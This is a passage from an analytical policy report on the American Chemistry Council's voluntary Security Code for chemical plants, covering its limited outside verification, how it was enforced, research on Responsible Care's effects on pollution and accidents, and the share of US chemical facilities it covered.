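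Other people also credited the code with more than it required. During the House hearing, someone described verification as covering the companies' assessments, and a witness wrote to correct the record. In May 2005 a *Washington Post* editorial praised the ACC's members for creating their own "inspectorate", and Durbin quoted the line in his written testimony. The ACC had no inspectors of its own. The newspaper may have meant the verifiers or the certification auditors, but neither did what most readers would expect of inspectors.

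### An insider's test of adequacy

DePasquale, the security specialist who had called the ACC's programme "smoke and mirrors", corrected the record as a witness. He compared a company under the code to a patient who diagnoses himself with a serious illness and decides he needs only aspirin. In this comparison, the verifier only confirms that the patient took the aspirin.

DePasquale added that the rules might have changed since his involvement. They had not, since GAO described the same limits in January 2006. His comparison of a company to a patient is accurate about the verifier but a little unfair about the company's assessment, because the company had to use an approved method. Still, nobody checked how well the company applied that method, and it chose its own security measures.

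He also explained how someone could test whether a plant's protection was adequate. Sandia had developed models, used at Energy Department and nuclear sites, that add up how long each barrier would hold an attacker and compare the total with the time that armed responders need to arrive. In his example, a fence with certain devices on it delays an attacker by six seconds. In simplified form, the protection works only if

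delay after detection > response time

The invented plant fails this test. Suppose a guard watching the new cameras sees an attacker start to climb the new fence. Climbing the fence takes 6 seconds, crossing the yard takes 90, and breaking into the tank enclosure and placing a bomb takes 60, for a total of 156 seconds. (Only the 6-second figure is DePasquale's.) If the police need eight minutes, they arrive more than five minutes too late. The attack succeeds even though the three measures the captain saw are all in place and working. The barriers around the tank, which the company rejected, might have delayed the attacker until the police arrived.

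DePasquale thought that every plant with dangerous chemicals should be able to stop an armed attacker before he reached them. Durbin answered that the need for armed responders depended on the risk at each site, and that some members employed armed guards while others worked with the local police. His reply was reasonable on how much protection a plant needs, but it did not address who should check that protection. A plant that relied on the police could still have asked an outsider to check whether they would arrive before an attacker reached the chemicals.

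A more sympathetic witness, who preferred voluntary standards and wanted regulation only as a last resort, reached a similar conclusion. He told the committee that the code "lacks fixed metrics and standards for quality control". This may be the underlying reason verification was so limited. The code set no minimum level of protection, so a verifier would have found no standard in it for judging whether protection was adequate.

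### The ACC's reasons

The ACC had explained in the guide that checking only physical measures would make verification visible and credible, protect confidential information about processes, and allow a wider range of people to take part. It added that process changes were too complex for most outsiders to verify, and reported general agreement on this in its meetings with interested groups.

Companies had good reason to keep some security information confidential. A vulnerability assessment describes the best ways to attack a plant, and details of a process can be valuable to competitors. Industry officials told GAO that companies might hesitate to share such information even with federal agencies unless the government could protect it. Showing a fire captain a new fence, however, reveals nothing secret, because the fence is visible from the road.

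The need for secrecy justifies limiting who reads an assessment, but not excluding every outsider. The Coast Guard reviewed the security plans of port sites. By June 2005 the Department of Homeland Security had also sent teams of government and industry experts to 38 facilities, where they looked for weaknesses and suggested remedies. The ACC itself told companies to choose verifiers who could keep sensitive information confidential, so a company could have shown its assessment to such a verifier.

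DePasquale's own evidence partly supports the ACC on this point. He said police officers are trained to investigate crimes, while security specialists are trained to analyse risks, barriers and response forces. Firefighters, he said, train to plug leaks, but a bomb would probably tear a tank open. The outsiders whom the ACC named first were therefore poorly qualified to judge whether a plant could withstand an attack. The federal total of 38 visits suggests that experts who could do so were scarce.

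Still, the ACC also accepted security consultants as verifiers, and some of them could presumably have judged an assessment. The association could have required expert review only for Tier 1 plants or for a random sample, which would have needed far fewer people than reviewing every plant.

The argument for deferring to the expertise of a plant's engineers is strongest for process changes, where an outsider who overruled them could make things worse. Durbin gave the House several examples of changes that look safer but can move the danger elsewhere. Smaller stocks can mean more trucks passing through the neighbourhood, and a less toxic chemical may need higher temperatures and pressures that put workers at risk. Chlorofluorocarbons once seemed safe because they do not burn, and their effect on the ozone layer emerged only later. He also quoted Sam Mannan, who directed a process safety centre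 at Texas A&M University, as saying that there was no systematic way to measure inherent safety.

That is a good reason not to let a fire captain decide whether a plant should change its process, but it hardly justifies exempting the change from verification, because the verifier only had to confirm that the company had done what it promised. Reductions in chemical stocks would often have been easy to confirm. GAO noted that state and local emergency officials already received plants' chemical inventories every year under the right-to-know law of 1986. If a reduction was large enough to show in those reports, the fire department might have been able to confirm it from its own files.

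Durbin described the verifiers as people "credible with the local community", and the ACC expected their visits to bring plants and local responders closer together. A similar federal programme, which brought companies and police together to protect the area around a plant, provides some evidence for that expectation. One company told GAO that the programme had helped it build a relationship with the local police, who then patrolled its fence on every shift. Local officials can offer advice as well as confirm a list. Allen Summers, a Kentucky fertiliser dealer who was not speaking for the ACC, told the House that fire and police officials often walked through his farm supply centre and recommended further measures.

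Trust is harder to defend as a reason for limiting the check. Neighbours who hear that the fire department has verified a plant's security may well conclude that the department thinks the plant is secure, when it has confirmed only that certain equipment is there. The people a community trusts most may also be the least able to judge whether that equipment would stop anyone. Letting the company choose the verifier adds to the problem. The ACC warned against using people who earned fees from the company for other work, but town officials may also be reluctant to embarrass a large local employer.

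By 2005 the ACC was requesting federal inspections that went well beyond what a verifier could do, but it kept one of its original limits. Durbin told the U.S. House of Representatives that the association would remain concerned about any law that let security officials "second-guess process safety decisions".

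## What held member companies to the code

A company that ignored the Security Code broke no law, but it risked its standing with other chemical executives, and the American Chemistry Council (ACC) could expel it if it persistently fell short. The ACC collected signed reports from its members and planned to publish completion rates from 2004. From 2005 it also required members to have their systems for managing safety, environmental protection and security certified by accredited auditors.

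### The velvet glove

The ACC had already spent more than a decade working out how hard to press its members. Under the first six Responsible Care codes, each company assessed itself once a year and its chief executive signed the result. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, companies at first had no deadline for putting the codes into practice, and only a consultant who added up the answers knew how any one company was doing. In 1996 the board set a deadline of 31 December 1999. It also agreed to give one of its committees the names of lagging companies, and board members and staff urged those companies to do more. In June 2000 the board decided to rank the 191 members on some aspects of their performance and send the ranking to all of them.

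The pressure to follow the code came from other chemical companies, mostly in private. The stated policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently operated in a way inconsistent with Responsible Care, but one board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox quote the line in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* and add that antitrust rules often limit how far competitors may punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

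ACC officials told GAO that as of April 2002 they had expelled no company for failing to comply with Responsible Care. Members probably faced more pressure than this suggests, since Nash heard that some companies had resigned when the association pushed them to improve. A resignation rids the ACC of a poor performer but does little for security, because the plant's neighbours still live beside the same tanks, which the code no longer covers.

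The Public Interest Research Group, an advocacy group, twice tested how well members kept a promise to make their health, safety and environmental policies public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) summarizes the results. In 1992 the group called 192 member plants and asked nine questions. Of the plants called, 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered every question, or about one in ten of all the plants called. When the group repeated the test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

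### Signatures and percentages

GAO concluded in March 2003 that the ACC lacked an enforcement mechanism. Members had to send in periodic updates, but the ACC did not verify that they had done what they reported. The finding about expulsions is weaker evidence because it dates from April 2002, two months before the board adopted the Security Code, so it shows only how the ACC acted under the older codes.

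The Security Code gave the ACC something firmer to hold members to, because it set deadlines for steps that a company either had or had not completed. The ACC said that from 2004 it would publish the percentage of members' plants that had finished their assessments and outside verification. It also asked an executive at each company to sign a statement by 30 June 2005 that the company had management systems in place for the whole code, including cyber security and the supply chain, which outside verifiers did not have to check.

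These tools had gaps. The ACC did not require a company to report its security improvements until outsiders had verified them. A Tier 2 plant that missed the June 2004 deadline for improvements could therefore say nothing until the verification deadline in September. And a fire chief or a neighbour could not learn from a percentage for the whole membership whether the local plant was late.

The ACC gave its results to GAO, which published them in *Protection of Chemical and Water Infrastructure* (2005) and a January 2006 study.

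| Result | As of | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| All of about 2,000 facilities had completed an assessment | May 2004 | The ACC, from members' reports |
| All Tier 1 facilities had made their improvements and had outsiders verify them | March 2005 | The ACC, from members' verification reports |
| About 90 percent of companies with Tier 2 facilities had done the same | March 2005 | The ACC, from members' verification reports |
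| 95 percent of members had signed the executive statement | 1 October 2005 | The ACC, from the signed statements |
| Members had spent about $2 billion on security since September 2001 | 2005 | The ACC's estimate |

The companies supplied every figure in the table, and their trade association passed them to GAO. The figures still have some value, because an association that wanted only to look good would probably not have reported that a tenth of its companies with Tier 2 plants were more than five months late, or that 5 percent of members, about seven companies, had not signed three months after the deadline. Signing also put an executive's name to a claim that an accident or a lawsuit might later test.

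The 100 percent completion rate for assessments is less impressive than it looks. Of the 2,000 facilities, about 100 were in Tier 1, 350 in Tier 2, 550 in Tier 3 and 1,000 in Tier 4. The code allowed a lighter assessment for Tier 4, so half of the assessments could be of that kind, and nobody outside the company had to judge the quality of the rest. The percentages also excluded companies that had resigned.

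The spending estimate has different weaknesses. Spread over 2,000 plants, $2 billion averages $1 million each, a serious sum for fences, guards and cameras. But Durbin (2005) told the Senate in July 2005 that the money had also gone on products and the supply chain. The total also does not show how much members would have spent after the attacks without any code, or whether they spent it on the right barriers.

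When companies fell behind, the ACC responded much as it had in the 1990s. It told GAO that it was contacting the companies that were late with Tier 2 to offer help, monitor their progress and make sure they finished. The Coast Guard had started to enforce a federal law on port security, and by the end of 2004 it had inspected all 2,924 port facilities under that law, including chemical plants. It found 97 percent in compliance, took 312 enforcement actions against 98 owners or operators, and restricted operations at 29 sites. Most port facilities and most ACC members followed their rules, but the Coast Guard, unlike the ACC, found violators itself and could issue warnings, impose fines or suspend part of a site's operations.

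### What GAO's visitors saw

GAO visited plants for its 2003 and 2005 reports, and these visits are the closest thing to an independent look at how members carried out the code.

For its 2003 report, GAO used EPA's accident-plan database to choose 27 high-risk plants in the states with the largest stocks of hazardous chemicals, and gave the list to the ACC. The ACC found eight that were willing to be visited. GAO went to six of them, and to a seventh plant that it had approached on its own. The ACC plants were on schedule and had ranked themselves on time, and several had named the team that would carry out the assessment. But GAO did its work between April 2002 and March 2003, before most of the code's deadlines, so the visits could show little more than a prompt start. The plants with the best security may also have been the most willing to be visited.

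The second round, between October 2004 and March 2005, was more informative because it came later. GAO interviewed officials at ten plants that belonged to members of the ACC or of SOCMA, the association of specialty chemical makers. All ten volunteered, and GAO chose mainly plants where, by the companies' own assessments, a release would severely affect the neighbours. All ten reported that they had assessed their vulnerabilities and drawn up plans. Eight said they had made every improvement they had planned. The other two were still building and used measures such as extra guard patrols until permanent barriers were ready.

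The interviews also revealed obstacles that no trade association could have removed. Three plants had trouble getting the Army Corps of Engineers, which protects wetlands, to approve fences, and two of them moved the fence line. Two other companies struggled to get railways to cooperate on security during deliveries and pickups, and an official from one of them said the railways followed lower security standards than the company did.

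Durbin told the Senate in July 2005 that GAO had "verified" the members' progress in this report. But GAO had stated in its account of its methods that it did not check whether the plants had made the improvements they described. It also warned that the ten plants did not represent the industry. Seven of the ten stood on navigable waterways and came under the port security law, so their managers had to satisfy the Coast Guard as well as the ACC. The visits therefore could not show how much of the work was due to the code alone.

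Durbin quoted a more favorable assessment from Robert Stephan, an acting under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, who had described "very legitimate, very real" improvements at ACC members' plants. Stephan's department had sent its own teams to chemical sites, so his assessment is better evidence than an interview. It suggests that many members took the code seriously, but it does not show what the least willing ones did.

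### Responsible Care's record on pollution and accidents

The effect of light pressure like this is easier to test for pollution than for security, because manufacturers have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to EPA every year since 1987, whether or not they belong to a trade association. King and Lenox (2000) used these reports to compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical makers from 1987 to 1996. Their sample contained 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but members owned about a third of the plants.

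The two researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would emit in each year, and measured how far every plant was from that level:

relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size and branch

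Members improved on this measure more slowly than non-members. The gap was statistically significant when King and Lenox compared firms with each other, but not when they compared each firm with itself over time. The second comparison had little data because it can detect an effect of membership only in firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that Responsible Care had made members worse, and more confident that it had not made them better than non-members. The industry as a whole cut toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade and improved faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme.

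King and Lenox also found that firms that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members. This fits what economists call adverse selection, in which a programme open to any firm attracts those with the most to hide. Firms may also join and then not do the work, which is known as moral hazard. Lenox and Nash later compared adverse selection across four trade association programmes. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) draws on that comparison and lists both problems, along with free riding, among the main challenges for self-regulation. But large and well-known firms were also more likely to join, and they had reason to want the programme to work because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them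 look dirtier at the start.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to account for the fact that firms choose whether to join. A company might join because of pressure at its New Jersey plant, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. They therefore used the characteristics of a firm's other plants to predict membership, and estimated the effect of membership itself on pollution. The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another, which may not always be true.

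In their working paper, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership did not reduce pollution for a given number of employees, and in several versions of the analysis it raised toxic air pollution by 7 to 9 percent. In the final version, published in 2013 and covering 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms, membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 percent on average. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase equalled roughly four years of reductions. The paper's warning applied only to programmes like Responsible Care before 2002, which had neither outside certification nor penalties.

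By contrast, in a companion study of 2,963 plants over the same years, the same two economists found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. A second method, which matched member plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Membership reduced accidents under both methods, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

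The benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that other chemical companies caught up.

### Certification from 2005

By 2002 the ACC knew the programme had a credibility problem. Debra Phillips, who managed Responsible Care for the association, wrote in 2006 that performance had levelled off in some areas and that people outside the industry were asking for independent oversight. Government rules had also caught up, and the share of Responsible Care that went beyond them fell from 87 percent in 1988 to 25 percent by 2002.

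In June 2002, the month it adopted the Security Code, the board approved a requirement that independent auditors certify every member's management system. That October, Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) carried the ACC's reply to King and Lenox, which pointed to its new management system and mandatory security programme. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise.

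The members argued hard about certification. According to Phillips, some feared it would turn an ethical commitment into paperwork, and others objected that nobody had shown that audits of management systems improve performance. Companies were also short of money and tired of audits, and none of the other national associations that ran Responsible Care, 52 in all, had taken this step.

A company could choose between two specifications. One was the ACC's own, which follows a cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting and includes the new security requirements. The other, RC14001, extends the international environmental standard ISO 14001 to health, safety and security and adds 27 requirements, including one to consider security vulnerability. Auditors for both checked whether the company had a working system for finding and correcting problems. GAO noted in 2006 that these audits included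 the company's security programmes, which made them broader than the one-time check of fences and cameras. They were also repeated, because a company had to renew its certificate every three years.

Certification was slow. GAO reported in 2003 that members' headquarters would need certificates by December 2005. In 2006, when the ACC had more than 120 members, Phillips counted just over 50 certified headquarters and about 100 certified plants. Li and colleagues give the end of 2007 as the deadline for the first round, so either the ACC relaxed the 2005 deadline or many members missed it. The plan was to certify only a sample of plants. Phillips expected about 300 plant certificates by the end of 2007, while members had reported roughly 2,000 plants under the Security Code.

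Two studies have tested whether certification changed results at the plants. Both compare the change at member plants after 2005 with the change over the same period at plants outside the programme:

effect of certification = change at member plants − change at other plants

In a hypothetical case where accidents fell by 1 per 100 plants among members and by 0.5 per 100 elsewhere, the estimated effect of certification would be a drop of 0.5 per 100. The comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole industry, such as a new federal rule or a recession.

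Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found that certification had no statistically significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities owned by 566 firms between 1996 and 2010, with or without accounting for firms' choice of whether to join. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions, on average, at 821 plants over the same years. This differed from their earlier work, a draft of which Li and colleagues had cited in 2014 as evidence that members cut pollution by more once certification began.

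If certification had transformed the way members ran their plants, the two studies should have shown some sign of it, since both had five or more years of data after the rule changed. They don't prove that certification was useless, though. A modest improvement would be hard to detect because accidents are rare and the first round of certificates ran until 2007, which left only a few years of data after that.

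### From pollution and accidents to security

These studies concern a programme that had weaker requirements than the Security Code. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing waste but did not say by how much, and no outsider had to check. The Security Code had deadlines and outside verification, so a finding that the older codes failed to cut pollution is weak evidence about whether companies built the fences they had promised. It is stronger evidence about areas such as training, communication and cyber security, where the Security Code, like the older codes, had vague requirements and let companies judge their own progress.

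Companies' own interests also matter. Toxic emissions mostly harm other people, so a firm can save money by ignoring them. An explosion can kill the company's own workers and destroy its plant. Li and colleagues suggest that certification made no difference to accidents partly because companies already had this reason to follow the safety rules. A terrorist attack would do the same kind of damage, so in this respect security is more like accidents than pollution, and the record is more encouraging on accidents than on pollution.

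Security resembles safety only up to a point. By the larger estimate, plants outside Responsible Care had about four accidents a year for every 100 plants, often enough for a manager to see the consequences of carelessness. Attacks on American chemical plants were so rare that a manager could neglect security for a whole career without consequence. If an attack did happen, most of the victims of a chlorine cloud might live outside the fence, so a company weighing only its own losses would spend too little on security.

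Nobody can test this with data like those on pollution, because no public register lists weak fences or unguarded tanks, and a year without an attack is no evidence that a plant is secure. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs "informed outsiders" who can investigate individual firms and impose sanctions. The Security Code's verifiers were outsiders, but they were not well informed and could not impose sanctions.

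King and Lenox cite the nuclear industry as a case where such sanctions existed. The industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects its members in private. But it has twice passed its assessment of a member to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. In 2002 the ACC had no such option for most chemical plants, because no federal agency could close them for poor security.

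## How many facilities the code reached

The ACC could press only its own members to follow the code. Those members, together with the specialty chemical makers who adopted it, ran about 7 percent of the sites that filed accident plans with EPA and roughly a quarter of the sites that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assigned to the chemical sector. ACC members made about 90 percent of the country's basic industrial chemicals, though.

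### The plants under the code

By July 2005 the ACC had 128 members, and *Chemical Facility Security* (Durbin 2005) gives an exact count of 2,040 for their sites. About 1,000 of these were RMP facilities. The rest held listed chemicals below the threshold amounts, or chemicals that EPA had not listed.

SOCMA adopted the code in December 2002. According to GAO, 36 of its 160 member companies also belonged to the ACC. The other 124 ran 273 plants, 77 of them RMP facilities. Adding the two associations without counting anyone twice gives:

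all plants: 2,040 + 273 = 2,313

RMP facilities: 1,000 + 77 = 1,077

GAO rounded these totals to 2,300 and 1,100. The ACC had almost 90 partner companies in 2003, mostly carriers, and GAO found it unclear to what extent all of them followed the code.

The number of facilities the code covered changed with membership. The ACC had about 180 members in late 2001 and had lost more than a quarter of them by mid-2005. Mergers may explain part of the fall, but ACC officials told GAO that a number of companies had left because Responsible Care cost too much. SOCMA's switch to its own programme in October 2005 took another 273 plants out of the code.

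About 270 of the ACC's sites also came under the federal port security law, so they would have faced security rules even without the code. At the other 1,770 or so, the code was probably the main security rule.

### Seven percent, a quarter or 90 percent

| What is counted | Calculation | Share under the code |
|---|---|---|
| RMP facilities, ACC members only | 1,000 of 15,000 | 7% |
| RMP facilities, ACC and SOCMA | 1,077 of 15,000 | 7% |
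| DHS's estimate of chemical manufacturing sites | 1,077 of 4,000 | 27% |
| Output of basic industrial chemicals, ACC members only | ACC's estimate | about 90% |

The 7 percent figure is the best guide to how many owners of dangerous chemicals had promised to follow the code, but it counts an ammonia tank in a farming town the same as a chlorine plant in a city. Representatives of the ammonia refrigeration and forest products industries told GAO that many of their sites were on EPA's list but were not likely targets. By contrast, process safety experts pointed out that the list omitted reactive chemicals, and New Jersey officials used wider criteria that included smaller stocks and additional substances. The figure also leaves out the thousand or so ACC member sites that were not RMP facilities.

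The estimate that the code reached a quarter of chemical manufacturing sites relies on a doubtful total. GAO reported DHS's figure of 4,000 such sites among the 15,000 RMP facilities. But every RMP facility has at least one process above EPA's threshold, many plants have several, and EPA counted only 3,758 such processes in chemical manufacturing. Unless EPA classified many manufacturers' processes under other industries, there were fewer than 4,000 of these plants.

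DHS officials defined the chemical sector to include companies that distribute and store chemicals, so the 4,000 probably included warehouses and terminals. If so, the code covered more than a quarter of the plants that made the listed chemicals. The exact share is unknown because the ACC's thousand RMP facilities may also have included some storage sites.

The 90 percent figure is a share of output. Durbin applied it to basic industrial chemicals, the bulk products from which other companies make plastics, fertilisers and fibres. Stephan (2005), the DHS official who had praised the members' improvements, told the Senate that ACC members accounted for 80 to 90 percent of all US chemical production by capacity. This claim is broader because it includes medicines, pesticides and specialty chemicals. Stephan also gave the membership as 150 companies, while Durbin gave it as 128 a month later,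 so Stephan's figures may have been out of date.

Output is the right measure of the code's reach when the concern is an attack meant to cut off the economy's supply of chemicals. Terrorists would have to attack the companies that make the chemicals, and the code covered most of that capacity. But output is a poor measure of the danger to neighbours, which depends on how much of a toxic chemical is stored on site and how many people live nearby. A plant can make a great deal of a chemical but store little of it because it ships the chemical out every day.

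### Where the chemicals were stored

ACC members sold much of what they made to customers the code did not bind. An EPA official told GAO that, according to the accident plans, the largest quantities of the most dangerous chemicals were at sites that used chemicals rather than sites that made them. These users included farm suppliers, petroleum and gas companies, cold storage warehouses, waterworks and sewage plants.

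GAO did not publish tonnages to support the remark, but in 2006 it published EPA's count of processes above the threshold, which shows how widely the chemicals were spread.

| Industry | Processes | Share | Security rules that applied to some sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, farm supply, fertiliser and pesticides | 5,767 | 29% | Voluntary schemes |
| Chemical manufacturing | 3,758 | 19% | The Security Code; port security law |
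| Water supply and wastewater | 3,456 | 17% | Federal law on drinking water systems |
| Energy | 3,045 | 15% | Port security law |
| Food and drink, including cold stores | 2,531 | 13% | Registration with the food regulator |
| Chemical warehousing | 238 | 1% | The distributors' own programme |
| Other, such as pulp and steel mills | 1,033 | 5% | Few |

Chemical manufacturing and warehousing together account for a fifth of the processes. Chemical users account for a little less than the remaining four-fifths, because the farming row includes some factories that make fertiliser and pesticides. Users were still clearly the largest group outside the code.

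A large chemical stock is not always a great danger. Many farm suppliers are small and rural, and a leak from one of their ammonia tanks might reach few homes. Waterworks are a greater concern because a city's treatment plant often has to be close to the people it serves and may hold railcar quantities of chlorine.

Nearly all chlorine producers had promised to follow a security programme, but most of the waterworks that bought chlorine had not. The Chlorine Institute's producers had 98 percent of the chlorine capacity of the United States and Canada, and the institute made executives of every member company sign a promise to follow Responsible Care or another industry security programme. Stephan told the Senate that the Security Code was mandatory for the institute's members, but according to GAO, they could choose a different programme, and the institute did not require anyone to check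 that they followed it. The institute's members also included a few large water treatment plants.

Some users were leaving EPA's list without any code. The list had 20,670 processes in GAO's 2003 report and 842 fewer in its 2006 report. Farming fell by 550 and water by 297, accounting for the whole net decline, while chemical manufacturing barely changed. A waterworks that switched from chlorine gas to a safer disinfectant would drop off the list, as would a farm supplier that closed. Corrections to the records could also lower the total, so the figures do not show how much of the decline improved safety.

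### DHS's list of dangerous sites

DHS wanted a shorter list than EPA's, so its officials took duplicates out of EPA's database, then 3,000 sites they believed had closed or no longer held enough chemicals to qualify. They removed another 8,000, including waterworks and fertiliser and pesticide distributors, because other parts of the government's infrastructure programme were responsible for them. About 4,000 sites remained.

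They then estimated how many people an attack on each site might harm, and changed EPA's method in several ways:

- They assumed that an attacker would release all of a site's chemicals, not only those in the largest vessel.
- They assumed that a toxic cloud would spread over a wedge of at most 60 degrees, a sixth of the circle that EPA uses.
- They compared the number of people nearby by day and by night.
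- They dropped some sites with flammable chemicals, whose release would not be catastrophic, and asked industry experts which sites mattered most to the economy.

The first change raises the estimates and the second lowers them. If 300,000 people are spread evenly across a circle around a plant, a 60-degree wedge with the same radius contains 50,000 of them.

DHS concluded that about 3,400 sites could each affect more than 1,000 people in a worst-case release, and that 272 of them could each affect more than 50,000. The 272 included chemical plants, refineries next to petrochemical plants and some sewage works, though DHS later said it had not meant to include the sewage works. EPA officials doubted that 3,000 sites had dropped out of the programme and offered to help interpret the data. DHS officials told GAO they saw no need for more help, because EPA was a safety agency without expertise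 in chemical security.

The code would have covered 32 percent of the 3,400 facilities if every RMP facility under the code had been among them. The true share was probably lower, since some members' plants would have fallen below the cut-off. Nobody could calculate the exact share because DHS had no data on how many RMP facilities belonged to trade association members.

The ranking also overstates the code's reach, because DHS had removed most of the users before making it. Congress later made similar exclusions. The 2006 law that let DHS regulate high-risk chemical sites left out drinking water plants, wastewater plants and sites in ports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security*.

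The closest thing to an official estimate came from Stephan in June 2005. He said that about 20 percent of high-risk sites were not taking part in any measurable voluntary security programme, according to FMLink's *Homeland Security secretary calls for regulations in chemical security* (2005). A month later Durbin used the same figure for high-risk sites that had not taken steps comparable to those of ACC members. Durbin's claim differs from Stephan's because a site can take part in a programme much weaker than the ACC's.

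The estimate is hard to reconcile with the other counts if "high-risk" meant all 3,400 sites. Four-fifths of 3,400 is 2,720, and the code could have covered at most 1,077 of these, so more than 1,600 would have had to belong to other programmes. The distributors' association estimated that its members had at least 350 RMP facilities, and there were only about 350 refineries and petrochemical plants in the country. Stephan may have meant the 272 most dangerous sites, in which case about 54 were in no programme. He may also have counted any site whose association had issued guidelines.

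### How far other rules could stretch the total

Other rules covered some sites outside the code. The table adds every large group of RMP facilities under a binding nationwide security rule that gave some role to an outsider, such as an auditor or a federal agency. This addition assumes that no site appears twice.

| Group | Sites added | Running total | Share of 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC and SOCMA members | 1,077 | 1,077 | 7% |
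| Distributors' association members | 350 | 1,427 | 10% |
| Drinking water systems under the 2002 law | 1,928 | 3,355 | 22% |
| Chemical sites under the port security law | 238 | 3,593 | 24% |

The last row probably adds almost nothing. The ACC told GAO that the port law covered about 270 of its members' plants. That is more than the 238 chemical sites the Coast Guard first reported and nearly all of the 300 it reported in July 2005. Some distributors may also have belonged to the ACC. Without the port sites, the share is about 22 percent.

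The distributors' figure could be too low or too high. The association said "at least" 350 and had about 1,380 sites in the United States and Canada. If all of those sites had been RMP facilities, the total would reach 31 percent. But EPA counted only 238 processes in chemical warehousing, so either many distributors' sites are listed under other industries or the association's estimate was too high.

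These rules also had different requirements. The drinking water law did not require systems to fix the weaknesses they found, and distributors did not have to carry out vulnerability assessments until 2006. The share stays close to 7 percent if it counts only sites that had to assess their weaknesses, act on what they found and have an outsider confirm the work.

A looser count would include farm suppliers. About 2,000 of their retail sites had used an online assessment tool. By April 2005, a separate industry scheme had inspected about 2,000 sites and found a security plan on file at 98 percent of them, but the inspectors did not check whether the owners had carried out the plans. Many sites may have both used the tool and been inspected. Adding 2,000 sites, and assuming all were RMP facilities, would bring the total in the table to 37 percent.

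In her opening remarks at the June 2005 hearing, Senator Susan Collins of Maine said that only a fraction of the country's chemical facilities were under federal security rules or voluntary industry standards, which even the loosest count supports (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Is the Federal Government Doing Enough to Secure Chemical Facilities*, 2005).

How much this mattered depended on which sites needed protection. In February 2003 DHS told GAO that all 15,000 should be required to assess and reduce their vulnerabilities. In June 2005 Stephan told the Senate that many chemical sites posed relatively low risk and that the government should concentrate on the most dangerous. The code left out at least 13,900 of the sites that DHS wanted covered in 2003. The gap was smaller under Stephan's approach, but DHS could not measure it.

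### What was known about the rest

GAO asked 16 trade associations what they expected of their members. Most offered advice.

| Industry | RMP facilities | What the association asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonia refrigeration | about 2,000, including non-members | Nothing binding; it published guidelines |
| Adhesives and sealants | most of about 250 sites | Nothing specific |
| Forest and paper products | 80 to 90 | Nothing binding; it gave out guidance |
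| Paint and coatings | about 50 | A promise to follow a programme with security steps, without outside checks |
| Explosives | 23 | Nothing binding, though federal law regulates explosives separately |

Some of these companies also belonged to the ACC and followed its code for that reason. Others belonged to no association, and DHS officials said they had trouble reaching them. DHS had not estimated how many companies across the sector took part in voluntary programmes.

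There was little evidence from inside the plants. EPA officials visited 30 high-risk sites to discuss security, but the government did not publish their findings. According to press accounts, reporters and environmental activists got into chemical sites every year from 2001 to 2005 and reached tanks or the computer rooms that controlled production. Some of those sites belonged to ACC members, so the code did not guarantee a secure plant. But press accounts tend to cover successful intrusions, and nobody counted the attempts that guards stopped.

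The broadest look at conditions across many plants came from workers. In 2004 the Paper, Allied-Industrial, Chemical and Energy Workers International Union published a survey of employees at 189 RMP facilities. As GAO summarised it:

- 44 percent said that their companies' preventive measures were effective in making the site less vulnerable to a terrorist attack.
- 38 percent said that their companies' preparations for responding to an attack were effective.
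- 28 percent said that no employees at their site had received training in how to respond to an attack since September 2001.

These answers are opinions, except the one about training, and people who did not call the measures effective may have been unsure. The union also had a stake in the result because it works to protect workers' safety. But its members walked through the gates every day and could see whether anyone checked their badges.

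The 189 sites were just over 1 percent of the 15,000, and a union survey is unlikely to have reached many small farm suppliers, which were among the sites least likely to have a security programme. GAO did not report how many of the 189 belonged to ACC members, so the survey cannot show whether plants under the code did better than the others. The finding on training does not distinguish the two groups either, because members had until eight months after the union published its results to train their staff.

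## Why other chemical firms and distributors stayed outside

Firms were outside the Security Code for different reasons. Some manufacturers had quit or never joined the American Chemistry Council (ACC). Small makers of specialty chemicals followed the code for almost three years, then left for a programme of their own. Chemical distributors already had a binding code, which their association had introduced in 1991. Businesses that only used chemicals were the largest group, and most of their trade associations offered them only advice.

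### Manufacturers who quit or never joined

ACC officials told GAO that a number of companies had left over the previous few years because of the cost of complying with Responsible Care. GAO did not report how many had left or how big they were. The published membership counts show a clear decline but not its cause.

| When | ACC members | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | 191 | Nash |
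| Late 2001 | about 180 | The ACC |
| May 2005 | 140 | A *Washington Post* editorial |
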